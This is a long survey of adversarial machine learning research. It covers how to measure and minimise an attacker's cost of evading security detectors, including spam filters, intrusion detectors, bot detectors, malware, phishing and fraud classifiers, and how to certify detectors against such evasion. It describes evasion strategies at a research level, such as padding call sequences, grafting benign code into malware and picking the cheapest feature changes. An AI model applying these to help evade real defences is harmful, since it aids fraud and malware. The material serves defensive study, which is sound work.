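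No fixed weight for inserting an A could reproduce this, because filler placed after B ruins the attack, while filler placed after B′ takes the attacker almost no effort. The list captures this difference because it has no action that leads from B C to B, 100 A's, C. It also covers changes that work only together, since switching from B C to E F can be a single action that skips the useless version E C.

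The transformation cost always obeys the triangle inequality. The lowest-cost series of actions from x to y, followed by the lowest-cost series from y to z, is itself a series from x to z, so the transformation cost from x to z can't exceed the sum of the other two. The costs of single actions may violate the inequality, as they do here, where the direct action takes 5 hours and the two-step route takes 3.

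The cost need not be symmetric. If everyone knows how to use C, an intruder can change B D back to B C in an hour, even though changing B C to B D took him 40 hours. If no series of actions leads from one version to another, the cost is infinite.

### Finding the cheapest evasion

*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) turns a list of the attacker's possible actions into a transformation graph. Each node is an input, each edge is an action with a positive cost, and a path's cost is the sum of its edges' costs. The attacker wants the lowest-cost path from the original input to one that the detector labels normal.

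The simplest reliable method, uniform-cost search, always continues from the unexplored version with the lowest total cost so far. In the toy graph it starts at B C and moves to B′ C, for a total of 2. From there it reaches the padded version with a total of 3 instead of 5. That version now has the lowest total of those left, and it passes the detector, so the search stops.

Larger graphs are harder to search. Kulynych and colleagues estimate that searching this way could take 36 years even for a bot detector with two features, each of which the attacker can raise or lower by up to 30 steps. They count every order of the same changes separately, although the changes produce fewer than 4,000 distinct accounts. But the detector they test has eleven numerical features with 20 possible ranges each, plus a list of six apps, which together allow about 10^16 combinations.

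A* search, a standard method from computer science, reduces the work by scoring each version as its total cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost, and continuing from the version with the lowest score. If the estimate is never too high, the first evading version that A* selects has the lowest cost, because any lower-cost one would have an unexplored version on its path with a lower score, which A* would have selected first.

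Kulynych and colleagues base their estimate on an ordinary norm, setting the cost of each action equal to the distance between the feature vectors before and after it. The total cost of the attacker's actions is then at least the direct distance to the detector's boundary, even if the direct route passes through impossible inputs. For a linear detector and the ℓ1 norm, this distance is the required drop in score divided by the largest weight. For the toy spam filter, the estimate is 1.67, the same value that multi-line search reached with an impossible vector. This is below 2, the lowest cost of a real message that evades the filter.

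A distance that measures cost poorly can therefore still be useful as a lower bound, as long as no action has a cost below the distance it covers. Free changes break this condition. If a detector counts calls, adding 100 A's moves the vector by 100 but takes the intruder one hour. The estimate may then be far too high, and A* may stop at a high-cost evasion and miss a lower-cost one. The researcher can reduce A's weight in the norm until the estimate never exceeds the true cost, but a lower estimate also gives the search less guidance.

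The other difficulty is computing the distance to the boundary. Linear detectors have a formula for it, but for most others the exact calculation is slow. A researcher short of time can multiply the estimate by a number greater than 1. A factor of 5, for example, makes the search faster and gives a result that costs at most five times the MAC.

### Two or four changes to a Twitter bot

Kulynych and colleagues tested the method on a linear detector of automated Twitter accounts, using data from 2016. The detector was 88% accurate. They divided each numerical feature, such as the number of tweets, into 20 ranges with roughly equal numbers of accounts. Each action moved one feature to a neighbouring range, or added or removed an app the account used for posting.

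For the 41 test accounts that the detector labelled as bots, the minimum-cost evasion took an average of 2.2 actions. Making the detector at least 75% confident that the account was human took an average of 3.9 actions. A* explored up to 32 times fewer accounts than uniform-cost search. With a factor of 5, the search ran about a thousand times faster, and every evasion it found without the 75% requirement still had the minimum cost.

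The MAC was up to 26 times the ℓ1 distance to the boundary in the unrestricted feature space, and up to 486 times for high-confidence evasions. The shortest path to the boundary passes through vectors that put an account partly in one range and partly in another, which no real account can be, so the ℓ1 distance makes the detector seem much weaker than it is here. The ℓ1 distance also doesn't reflect the number of actions an attacker needs. The detector records which range a feature is in by setting one of 20 bits, so moving up seven ranges changes two bits, the same as moving up one, even though it takes seven actions in the graph.

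Counting actions is still a rough measure of effort, because moving up one range may take two new tweets or two thousand. In another version of the test, Kulynych and colleagues priced the actions in dollars and let the attacker buy only tweets, replies, likes and retweets. He could disguise 70% of the bots, for $36 on average, but only 19% with high confidence. The other bots might not be safe from an attacker who could also wait for the account to age or use another app.

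The method can't always guarantee minimal cost. In a second experiment, a web user adds dummy packets to his traffic to prevent website fingerprinting. Each packet costs 1, but the classifier's features depend on the packets in a way that no norm matches, so the A* estimate isn't available. Kulynych and colleagues instead used hill climbing, which keeps only the best version at each step. It disguised all 577 recorded visits, adding 12 packets on average and at most 52. These figures are upper bounds on the MAC, so disguises with fewer packets may exist.

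The Twitter graphs also contain accounts that can't exist, because they allow an attacker to raise an account's number of tweets without changing its average number of likes per tweet. If a real account with 100 tweets posts another 100 that nobody likes, that average falls by half.

### Which changes are real?

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call by-products of this kind side-effect features. They write the features of a changed object as

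φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where z is the original object, T is the series of changes, φ is the feature map, x is the original feature vector, δ is the change the attacker wanted, and η is the side effect. If he adds a function call to a program, for example, he also has to add valid arguments and whatever other code the call depends on, and each addition may alter more features. Side effects can make the program look more malicious or less. The same piece of code can also have different side effects in different programs, so a researcher can't work them out once for each action and put them in the list.

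Pierazzi and colleagues ask researchers to specify four constraints before they look for attacks:

- *Available transformations* are the changes the attacker can make, such as adding code but not removing it.
- *Preserved semantics* covers what has to stay the same, such as the malicious behaviour of a program. Researchers check this with a set of tests, because no general method can decide whether two programs do the same thing.
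- *Plausibility* means that a person who inspects the object would take it for a genuine one.
- *Robustness to preprocessing* means that the change survives whatever the defender does to the input before classifying it. A defender who strips out calls with no effect would undo the padding in the toy intrusion.

These constraints define which changes are possible and what still counts as the same attack, but not what a change costs. The attacker in this framework looks for the permitted changes that make his object seem most harmless, regardless of cost. A researcher who wants a MAC therefore has to assign a cost to each change.

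Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that an attack with a real object can exist only if some permitted change to its feature vector evades the detector. They show that such a change is enough for a real attack if the attacker can produce every permitted vector with a real object. This is nearly true of images but rarely true of software.

"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" tested its framework on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. The targets were DREBIN, a linear detector that looks for components such as permissions and web addresses, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. The attack copied working code from harmless apps into malicious ones so that the added code never ran.

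Every app that the tool altered evaded both detectors, though this 100% rate excludes apps on which the program-analysis software failed. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. The researchers checked that the altered apps installed and started, but relied on the design of the attack to preserve the malicious behaviour.

Evading Sec-SVM required more feature changes than evading DREBIN, typically more than 50. But one piece of copied code changes many features at once, and the apps that evaded Sec-SVM differed little in size and other statistics from those that evaded DREBIN. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring effort with ℓp distances overestimates the robustness of Sec-SVM. The experiment is good evidence for that conclusion, but it provides little evidence about current Android detectors.

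### When one feature can stand in for another

A much simpler way to include the attacker's options is to keep the sum over features and allow substitutions. In 2014, Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, proposed the cost

c(x′, x^A) = Σ_i min_j a_i · |x′_j − x^A_i|

where x′ is the altered message and a_i is the importance of feature i to the attacker. F_i is the set of features that can stand in for feature i, including i itself. The minimum covers only those features j in F_i whose values differ between x^A and x′. If none of them has changed, the term is zero.

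Suppose "money" and "cash" can replace each other and both have an importance of 1. If the spammer changes "money" to "cash", the usual ℓ1 cost is 2, because one word disappears and another appears. The new formula gives a cost of 0. Its term for "money" compares the old value of "money" with the new value of "cash", and both are 1. Its term for "cash" compares the old value of "cash" with the new value of "money", and both are 0. If the spammer only deletes "money", the term for that word is 1, because no substitute has appeared.

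On a collection of Enron emails, evasion had a much lower cost by this measure than by the ℓ1 distance, and the gap grew with the number of permitted substitutes. Li and Vorobeychik's attacker, like Dalvi and colleagues' spammer, leaves his message unchanged if the cost of every disguise is too high. A researcher who ignores substitutes would therefore expect many attackers to give up when the cost is in fact low enough for them to continue. The same applies to intrusions, since Unix has several commands that display a file and more than one way to copy it.

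The formula assigns no penalty to permitted substitutions, so the choice of sets is crucial. A set that contains "complimentary", "free" and "loose" would let the spammer write "loose gift" without penalty. A researcher could leave that message out of a transformation graph.

### A distance made of large actions

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, use a distance whose unit is a large action. A PDF file is a tree of objects, with branches for its pages, its metadata and so on. Their subtree distance counts the branches directly under the root that differ between two files:

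d(x, x′) = #( (S_x ∪ S_x′) − (S_x ∩ S_x′) )

where S_x is the set of such branches in file x. (Read literally, the formula would count the old and new forms of an altered branch separately, but Chen and colleagues count them as one difference.)

Adding one page counts as a distance of 1, and so does adding a thousand pages or rewriting the metadata. A change to the pages can alter up to 1,195 of the detector's feature values, while a change to the metadata can alter at most 4, so the ℓ1 distances can differ by a factor of about 300. For an attacker, pasting in pages from a harmless document may be just as easy as editing the metadata.

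Chen and colleagues trained neural networks to resist insertions and deletions within a given number of branches. They then calculated the share of malicious files for which they could prove that no such change produces the label "harmless". The table gives this share for an ordinary network, a network trained on changes to one branch, and a network trained on both those changes and insertions anywhere.

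| Changes the attacker may make | Ordinary network | Trained on one branch | Trained on insertions anywhere too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions in one branch | 90% | 99.7% | 99% |
| Deletions in two branches | 50% | 85% | 59% |
| Insertions in one branch | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| Insertions in all 42 branches | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| *False alarms* | *0.07%* | *0.56%* | *1.89%* |

In each case with a zero, a simulated attack on the feature vectors succeeded for every file, so the zeros don't come from a weak method of proof.

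### What if the list leaves out an action?

Suppose the researcher who drew the toy graph overlooked C′, a call that does the same damage as C and often follows B in normal runs. The sequence B C′ would pass the detector, and if the intruder could switch to C′ in half an hour, the true MAC would be 0.5 instead of 3. The original graph would not have revealed the mistake, and A* would still have returned 3 as the guaranteed minimum.

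Adding an action to the list can lower the MAC but never raise it. If the listed costs are correct, the MAC calculated from an incomplete list is therefore an upper bound on the true MAC. A defender needs a lower bound, which the list can give only if it omits no low-cost action.

There is usually no way to check that such a list is complete. Pierazzi and colleagues say it isn't feasible to write down a fixed set of transformations that covers everything a program might do. Their own attack borrows code from existing apps, so its options grow whenever someone publishes a new app.

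Chen and colleagues show how badly a defense can fail when the list omits an action. They tested monotonic classifiers, in which adding features can only make a file look more malicious. One of these provably kept its verdict on 99% of malicious files, whatever the attacker inserted. An attack that could also delete content and move the exploit to another part of the file evaded this classifier for every file, with at most ten feature changes. Another attack hid malicious content in a harmless PDF, starting from a file that their guarantees didn't cover. The network trained on changes to one branch detected none of the 250 resulting files, and the one also trained on insertions anywhere detected 51%.

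Defenders can reply that a list doesn't have to be exact if it errs toward including too much. Chen and colleagues allow any content within a branch, including content that would break the exploit. Their proofs therefore cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet, as long as these stay within the permitted branches. But a detector that has to tolerate more changes also raises more false alarms, because it confuses more harmless files with disguised malware.

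An incomplete list may also be good enough for training a detector. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) report in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* that their training methods still work when their model of the attacker is somewhat wrong. This is reassuring if the model slightly misjudges the effort each action takes, but less so if it omits an action the attacker can take.

Chen and colleagues make a similar case with attackers who ignore the limits on their list. They ran an automated attack that inserts, deletes and replaces parts of a PDF at random and keeps the changes that help. For every file, the attack eventually evaded the network trained on changes to one branch, but it needed up to 21 times as many changes as it did against the comparison networks. The network also trained on insertions anywhere still detected 44% of the files after three weeks of an attack designed specifically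 against it. Chen and colleagues think the search got stuck and needs improvement, so a better attack might well evade this network too.

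## Can the cost be stated in money, effort or lost attack value?

A search for the lowest-cost series of actions is only as reliable as the cost assigned to each action. Stating costs in dollars or days, rather than in feature units, lets a defender compare them with how much attackers earn and how long attackers can wait.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, measure an attacker's cost in money for tabular data, where a record's columns hold different kinds of values, such as an amount, a card type and an email domain. They ask whether changing a payment from $200 to $201 is imperceptible, and whether changing the device from an Android phone to an iPhone is. Neither question has a clear answer, and a fraudster cares how much the change costs him rather than whether it is imperceptible.

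### A budget or a profit

In their first model, the attacker has a fixed budget ε (here an amount of money, not the accuracy of a near-optimal search). He attacks if he can find a feasible record x′ that the detector accepts and that satisfies

c(x, x′) ≤ ε

where c is the price of turning the original record x into x′. The price can differ between directions. In the experiments it is a sum of prices per feature, as in the game of Dalvi and colleagues.

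The second model adds the gain g, which is what the attacker earns if x′ gets through. His utility is

u(x′) = g(x′) − c(x, x′)

and he goes ahead only if it is at least τ, the smallest profit he will accept. If his changes don't affect the gain, this is the same as giving him a budget of g(x) − τ, which differs from record to record.

Suppose a fraudster wants to make three payments. In the study's price list, changing the device type costs 10 cents, changing the email domain costs 20 cents, and changing the type of payment card costs $20. The last two columns show whether he attacks under each rule.

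| Payment | Cheapest change that passes | Cost | Profit | Budget of $10 | Profit of at least $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | card | $20.00 | −$5.00 | no | no |
| $40 | email domain | $0.20 | $39.80 | yes | no |
| $200 | card and device | $20.10 | $179.90 | no | yes |

A defender who expects a budget of $10 will protect the $40 payment and neglect the $200 one, where he has more to lose.

The gain also makes it possible to count lost attack value. If the fraudster gets a $2,000 payment past the detector by cutting it to $500, he spends nothing on the change but loses $1,500. Adding what he spends to what he loses gives

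A(x) = c(x^A, x) + g(x^A) − g(x)

where each gain is what the input would earn if it got through. For the toy intruder, deleting C then costs the full value of the damage, and inserting 100 A's costs a slight delay. The formula needs a value for g, though, and the damage from an intrusion is much harder to price than a payment.

Kireev and colleagues mostly keep the attacker's gain fixed. When they also let the attacker change the payment amount, his results against ordinary detectors hardly changed. Detectors trained against profit-seeking attackers still did better than ordinary ones, but stricter training no longer reliably reduced the number of successful attacks. Kireev and colleagues suspect this is because the training assumed a fixed gain.

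### What the attacker's money bought

The simulated attacker changes one feature at a time, always picking the change that improves his score most per dollar. The median attack cost the true minimum, but a few cost over 100 times as much.

On a set of about 600,000 card payments, the attack succeeded 45% of the time with a budget of $10 and 57% with $30, averaged over three detectors. The $10 budget covers a new device type and email domain, which together cost 30 cents, so a fraudster with 30 cents could do as well as one with $10. The $30 budget also covers the card.

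The results for Twitter bots depend heavily on the attacker's gain. With a budget of $1,000, the attacker could disguise 80% of the accounts. If he refused to spend more than an account was worth, he could disguise only 22%. The study values an account at its number of followers, in effect a dollar per follower, and this assumption accounts for much of the difference between a weak detector and a fairly strong one.

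In the third dataset, of home-loan applications, the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000. That figure includes the whole loan as gain, which is accurate only if the borrower never repays. Several prices are given only as illustrations, such as $1,000 for a forged document. But the model can include prices that no norm would produce. In the model, a person can pay $10,000 to halve the gap between his credit score and the maximum of 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 then costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95, even though the first change is five times as large.

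### Guessing the attacker's aim

Kireev and colleagues also trained detectors on simulated attacks. This worked well when they had modelled the attacker correctly. On the payment data, an attacker seeking profit succeeded only if willing to accept a smaller profit than the training had assumed.

Detectors trained against profit-seekers also resisted attackers with a fixed budget, but training against fixed-budget attackers protected less reliably against profit-seekers. On the loan data it gave little protection, and when the budget used in training was $4,000, some profit-seekers earned more than they would have against an untrained detector. A fixed budget gives small and large loans the same protection, although an attacker will spend far more on a large one.

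The study compares these defences with ignoring every feature the attacker can change. For Twitter bots, ignoring them lowers accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so more elaborate training could improve on this very little. For payments, accuracy falls from 75.5% to 68.5%, which leaves room for a better defence. But training against a budget of $30 reduced accuracy so much that ignoring the features was preferable, which is unsurprising because $30 pays for every change on the list.

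The defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's prices, because a detector that resists an attacker who pays those prices also resists anyone who pays more. Kireev and colleagues still name the need to estimate the attacker's aim, prices, budget and gains as their main limitation, and they leave the effects of wrong estimates to future work.

### Training trees with an expert's ranking

An expert who can't name a price may still know which features are harder to change. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, use such rankings to train tree ensembles. (Chen and Wang also led the study of PDF malware.)

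The expert rates each feature twice, once for increases and once for decreases. He considers how much the change costs, whether it disables the attack, whether it makes the attacker conspicuous, and whether the attacker starts from a malicious or a harmless example. He then classes the change as negligible, low, medium or high cost. The class limits how far the attacker can move the feature, for example by 12% of its range for negligible cost, 6% for low, 3% for medium and 0% for high. These limits define a box around every training example.

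An ordinary tree-building algorithm tries many thresholds and keeps the one that best separates malicious examples from harmless ones. Before comparing thresholds, the cost-aware algorithm finds the examples whose boxes reach across each threshold and puts each of those examples on whichever side makes the separation worse. In the paper's illustration with six examples, the ordinary algorithm's threshold classifies all six correctly, but an attacker can push two across it. A different threshold gets one wrong, but an attacker can't push any of the others across, so it gets five right with or without an attack.

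Chen and colleagues tested this on tweets with spam links, using 25 features. Only three have a high cost to change in either direction. One is the geographical distance between the servers that redirect the user, which is hard for a spammer to shorten if he relies on hijacked machines around the world. In the table, "equal limits" means the attacker can move every feature by the same share of its range, as under an ℓ∞ distance.

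| Training | Accuracy | False alarms | Average evasion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 |
| Ranked limits of 12%, 6%, 3% and 0% | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 |
| Ranked limits of 9%, 6%, 3% and 3% | 97.82% | 2.65% | 0.104 |
| Equal limits of 3% | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 |
| Equal limits of 10% | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 |

The paper's main result is a 10.6-fold increase in the cost of evasion, from 0.010 to 0.106. But false alarms also rise, from about 630 to 2,900 of the 71,070 harmless tweets in the test. The detector with equal limits of 10% is even costlier to evade, so the advantage of the ranking is a better trade-off between evasion cost and accuracy.

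Part of that advantage may come from the newer training algorithm rather than the ranking, because the detectors with equal limits used an older algorithm. On four other datasets, where both algorithms used equal limits, evading boosted trees trained with the newer algorithm took changes 1.25 times as large, on average, as evading those trained with the older one.

The evasion cost is a weighted sum of feature changes, each measured as a share of the feature's range, so it isn't an amount of money either. The weights are 1, 2 and 4 for the first three classes and infinite for the last. A cost of 0.106 equals moving one negligible-cost feature by about a tenth of its range. The weights come from the same expert ranking as the first set of limits, so if the expert misjudged a feature, the test would contain the same mistake.

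### Four phishing detectors with the same median cost

*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) measures cost by how long a change takes. Its public dataset has 11,055 websites with 30 features, each rated suspicious (−1), neutral (0) or legitimate (1). The attacker can only make features look more legitimate. One unit of cost represents a change a phisher can make within a day, and four units represent one that takes several weeks.

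| Features | Cost of one step | Cost of going from −1 to 1 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface, such as links and certificate | 1 | 2 | hours to days |
| Length of domain registration, search listing | 3 | 6 | days to weeks |
| Infrastructure, such as domain age and traffic | 4 | 8 | weeks to months |

The time limit comes from earlier research, which found that the median phishing campaign lasted less than 21 hours and that 95% ended within 72 hours. Under a stricter schedule, the attacker therefore may not make an infrastructure feature look fully legitimate.

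The study uses uniform-cost search to find the exact MAC, which it calls the minimal evasion cost. The table gives the results under the basic schedule for 300 phishing sites that all four detectors had caught. The last column shows the share of the attacker's changes that were to each detector's three most frequently changed features.

| Detector | Accuracy | Median MAC | Middle half of sites | Changes to top three features |
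|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.7% | 2 | 1 to 2 | 96% |
| Random forest | 95.0% | 2 | 2 to 3 | 84% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 95.3% | 2 | 2 | 89% |
| XGBoost | 96.5% | 2 | 2 to 3 | 82% |

At a cost of 2, an attacker can fully repair one surface feature or take two single steps. For the boosted trees, the three main features were where the page's links point, where its forms send data, and its security certificate. The detectors combine the features differently, but they were all trained on the same sites and rely on these inexpensive signs of legitimacy. Replacing one detector with a more accurate one therefore doesn't change what the typical phisher has to do.

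Allagan and colleagues express this as a cost floor. If a share α of the detected sites can evade detection after a single change at the lowest cost, then at least that share has a MAC no higher than that cost. They acknowledge that the proof is elementary. With all features, about 31% of sites could evade detection at a cost of 1. That is too few to determine the median, so the shared median of 2 is an experimental result and doesn't follow from the proposition. The proposition also doesn't limit every possible detector, because one that gave no weight to surface features would have no sites that could evade it at the lowest cost.

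Removing features helps only if no low-cost way to evade detection remains. With eight features, mostly about infrastructure, the median MAC was still 2, because the set included the certificate and nearly every attack began with it. When the stricter schedule also applied, 17 to 19% of sites could no longer evade the three tree-based detectors within a budget of 18, but the median for the remaining sites was still 2. Logistic regression gained no such protection. The smaller set also reduced the tree-based detectors' accuracy to about 90%.

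### What changed when the prices did?

The study then multiplied surface costs by 2, 3 or 4, which raised the median for the boosted trees to 4, 6 or 8. Halving or doubling infrastructure costs did not change the median, because the lowest-cost attacks rarely used those features. Changing every cost at random by up to 20% also left the median at 2 in all 50 trials.

The number 2 therefore results largely from the chosen unit, but the finding that a few surface features dominate is more stable. Allagan and colleagues say this finding depends on the order of the prices, but their test suggests that isn't the whole explanation. At four times the original price, a one-step change to a surface feature costs 4, while a one-step change to the registration length costs 3. The same three features still dominated, so the detectors' reliance on them must matter too.

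Moving the certificate to the middle price group raised the median from 2 to 3 for the eight-feature set, but had no effect with all 30 features, where the attacker had other cheap options. An error in one feature's price matters most when the attacker has few alternatives to changing that feature.

These results are good evidence about this dataset, which dates from 2015 and lacks many signals that newer detectors use. The attacker in the study also can't add content designed to look harmless, so the true MAC may be lower.

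### Measuring effort without prices

A researcher can also count the attacker's effort directly. The theorems on near-optimal evasion count queries, but some queries take more effort or carry more risk than others. Sending a test email to one's own account takes almost no effort, while a test against a company's live intrusion detector may raise an alarm. In the phishing study, a simple search with only 50 queries did nearly as well as the exact search. With the full set of features, the share of sites that withstood a budget of 2 was at most eight percentage points higher under the simple search than under the exact one.

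Computing time measures how hard it is to find an evasion, not how hard it is to carry out. Finding the lowest-cost evasion took a median of 0.3 seconds per phishing site. For tree ensembles, Chen and colleagues report that the exact method of Kantchelian and colleagues can take up to an hour per input. Both times are short compared with the weeks a new domain needs to look established.

For attacks on a detector's training, one can count the inputs an attacker has to supply. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, study a detector that draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of past traffic and retrains on everything it accepts. By sending inputs at the edge of the sphere, the attacker gradually pulls it towards the intrusion he wants to send. If the detector starts with N ordinary examples and he has to move the centre by D radii, he needs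 at least

N · (e^D − 1)

inputs. With 1,000 ordinary examples, this is about 1,700 inputs for one radius and 19,000 for three. D is a distance in feature space, but here the researcher can calculate how much work it causes instead of assuming that the two are proportional.

Even this count measures only part of the effort. In a version with no earlier traffic, moving the sphere by three radii takes at least 27 inputs over four rounds of retraining, but possibly only 10 over ten rounds. An attacker in a hurry would therefore send more inputs than one who could wait through more rounds.

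Practitioners often use a rougher scale. David Bianco's blog post *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013) ranks the clues that defenders use to detect an intruder by how much trouble it causes him when they block each one. IETF's *Indicators of Compromise* (2023), a document from the body that develops internet standards, lists the levels from least to most painful:

1. Hash values, which are short fingerprints of particular files
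2. IP addresses
3. Domain names
4. Traces that the attack leaves on networks and computers
5. The attacker's tools
6. His tactics, techniques and procedures

An attacker can change a file's hash by recompiling his program, but he needs a new strategy if defenders can recognise his general way of working. Ranking these changes by difficulty gives no amounts, so a defender can't use the ranking to work out whether ten new domain names are more trouble than one new tool.

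Experts may also disagree about the order. The pyramid puts domain names above IP addresses, while Chen and colleagues rate extra domain names as a low cost for spammers and extra IP addresses as a medium one. Both can be right, because an intruder with access to many hijacked machines can switch addresses easily, but a spammer who rents reliable servers has to pay for each one.

### What does a price per input leave out?

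Many attackers pay once for something they can use repeatedly. Kireev and colleagues price a change of device type at 10 cents because software makes it easy, but somebody first has to obtain the software. If the preparation costs F, each attack costs v, and the attacker makes n attacks, the average cost is

F/n + v

Suppose the fixed cost F is $5,000 and the cost per attack v is 30 cents. A single attack costs $5,000.30, but 10,000 attacks cost 80 cents each. If each attack brings in $40, the attacker makes a profit from the 126th onwards. An estimate of 30 cents per attack is therefore nearly right for a large criminal operation and far too low for someone who attacks only once.

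The risk of being caught can matter more than the price of the change. Kireev and colleagues suggest subtracting the expected loss from the gain. In the $200 payment above, the fraudster spends $20.10 to get past the detector. Suppose he still has a 5% chance of being caught, and would then lose the payment and another $3,000. His expected profit falls from $179.90 to $19.90. At a 10% chance, he loses $140.10 on average. Repeating the attack spreads the preparation cost over more payments but also gives investigators more chances to find him.

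The cost of the same change also differs between attackers. A phisher who registers a domain today can't make it a year old by tomorrow, but one who registered a domain last year already has one that old. Someone who breaks into an established website gets both its age and its traffic. The infinite cost in the strict phishing schedule therefore applies only to an attacker who has nothing but a newly registered domain.

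A cautious defender would use the prices paid by the best-equipped attacker he expects to face. But he may then have to train against so many affordable changes that the detector loses too much accuracy, as happened with the $30 budget for card payments.

### Prices go out of date

Kireev and colleagues took some of their prices from illegal online markets when they wrote the paper, and those prices can change within months. The phishing study puts website certificates, which phishers can now get free, in its lowest price group. Chen and colleagues justify one of their ratings partly by the 140-character limit on tweets, which Twitter had already doubled in 2017.

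Estimates in expert hours can go out of date especially fast, because software may take over the expert's work. Pierazzi and colleagues, for example, built a tool that disguises Android malware automatically.

AI systems that can carry out attack steps could have the same effect on tasks that have no specialized tool. Suppose a step takes a human expert 20 hours at $100 an hour, or $2,000. If an AI system succeeds in one run out of four and each run uses $50 of computing, the expected cost of a success is $200. Running several attempts at once would also shorten the wait, although failed runs might alert the defender. The $2,000 estimate would still be correct for an attacker without such a system, but it would be ten times too high for one who has it.

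## What can be proved without a trusted metric?

An estimate of the attacker's cost can be wrong and still support a guarantee, provided that the researcher knows how wrong it might be. Suppose d(x) is a convenient distance from the base attack to x, and the true cost always lies between two multiples of that distance:

a · d(x) ≤ A(x) ≤ b · d(x)

Let m be the smallest distance of any evading input. If a search finds an evading input within a factor 1+ε of m, its true cost is at most b · (1+ε) · m. Every evading input has a distance of at least m, so the true MAC is at least a · m. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that the search result costs at most

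(b/a) · (1+ε)

times the true MAC. A certificate carries over more simply. If the detector's verdict stays the same within distance r, an evading input has to be more than r away, so its true cost is more than a · r.

Suppose d counts edits, and each edit costs the attacker between one cent and $100. Then b/a is 10,000, and with ε = 0.1 the attack that the search finds may cost 11,000 times the true MAC. For example, suppose ten one-cent edits evade the detector and so do eleven $100 edits. The distances are 10 and 11, so the search may return the second attack, which costs $1,100, when the first costs 10 cents. A certificate for 128 edits, like those that RS-Del gives for malware, guarantees only that evasion costs more than $1.28.

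Under these prices, comparisons between detectors are also less reliable. One detector is certain to have a higher MAC in dollars than another only if its MAC in edits is more than 10,000 times as large.

If some changes are free, then a = 0. The certificate then guarantees nothing about the attacker's cost, and the search guarantee also fails because b/a is no longer finite. Forbidden changes make b infinite, so the search guarantee fails, but the certificate still holds because it uses only a.

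Rough estimates of the attacker's costs can still help a lot. If costs are additive and each estimate is within a factor of two of the true cost, a distance weighted by those estimates has b/a of at most 4. But if even one change that costs the attacker nothing has a positive estimate, a is zero again.

Cullen and colleagues prove the certificate rule for the special case where the attacker's cost follows a different norm from the certificate's. For a picture with 3,072 colour values, an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 1/√3072, or about 0.018. The certificate still holds against an attacker who can change every value slightly, but the radius it guarantees may be very small.

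### An order instead of a distance

When adding content takes an attacker no effort, a useful proof has to hold for any number of additions. Monotone detectors allow such a proof because adding content can never lower their score.

The toy spam filter subtracts a point for each "meeting", so the spammer can evade it by adding that word five times. If the defender stops subtracting those points, adding text can't lower a message's score, so the base attack scores at least 9 whatever the spammer adds.

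The defender loses accuracy as a result. A genuine invitation with one "cheap" (2 points), one link (3 points) and two "meetings" used to score 3 and pass, but now it scores 5. Raising the limit from 4 to 5 would let it through, but would also let through an advertisement that contains one "cheap" and one link.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz state the idea without a distance in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025). They write P ⪯ P′ if the attacker can turn program P into P′ using a given set of changes. This relation assigns no number to the changes and need not be symmetric.

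If permitted changes never lower any feature, P ⪯ P′ implies φ(P) ≤ φ(P′), where φ is the feature map. If the score f also never falls when features rise, then f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)). A program above the alarm threshold therefore stays above it after any permitted change.

When such a detector flags an attacker's base attack, he needs to make at least one change outside the permitted set to evade it. If the cheapest of these changes costs $500, the MAC is at least $500, even though he can make millions of other changes for free. An ordinary distance with a = 0 could not give this bound.

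### Choosing features that only go up

An attacker who edits a program might lower the value of almost any feature, so the choice of features matters as much as the classifier. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) examined 13 categories of features for Windows programs to determine which ones an attacker could easily change, and in which direction. They kept eight categories and about 100,000 of the 200,000 features.

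Incer and colleagues had to redesign some features. An attacker can strip a trusted company's digital signature from a program but can't easily obtain one for his malware, so they set the signature feature to 1 when the signature is missing. They also replaced separate features for each packer (a tool that hides a program's contents) with one feature for any packer, because switching between packers would lower one feature and raise another. This change to the detector solves the substitution problem that Li and Vorobeychik addressed in their cost formula.

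The proof takes these judgments about attackers as given. For example, Incer and colleagues assume that an attacker won't remove a library that the malware uses, although they say the attacker could probably get the same functionality another way. If that is easy, the theorem is still true but no longer describes the attacker. This is how the monotone PDF classifier that Chen and colleagues tested was evaded by an attack that could also delete and move content.

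The same approach can work for sequences. In the toy intrusion, inserting A's hides the attack from a sliding window, but a feature that records whether C occurs anywhere after B would still detect it after any number of insertions. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies monotone neural networks to logs of a program's activity, so that new log lines can only raise the estimated probability that the program is malware. The verdict can then change only from benign to malicious while the program runs, which suits a detector on a user's machine.

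But monotonicity can't separate an attack from normal activity that looks identical. Suppose a normal run of the toy program contains B, then 200 A's, then C. An intruder can turn his base attack into the same sequence of call names by inserting A's. Any detector that flags the base attack, and still flags it after any number of insertions, must also flag this normal run. The defender has to accept the false alarm, limit the insertions he protects against, or record more than call names.

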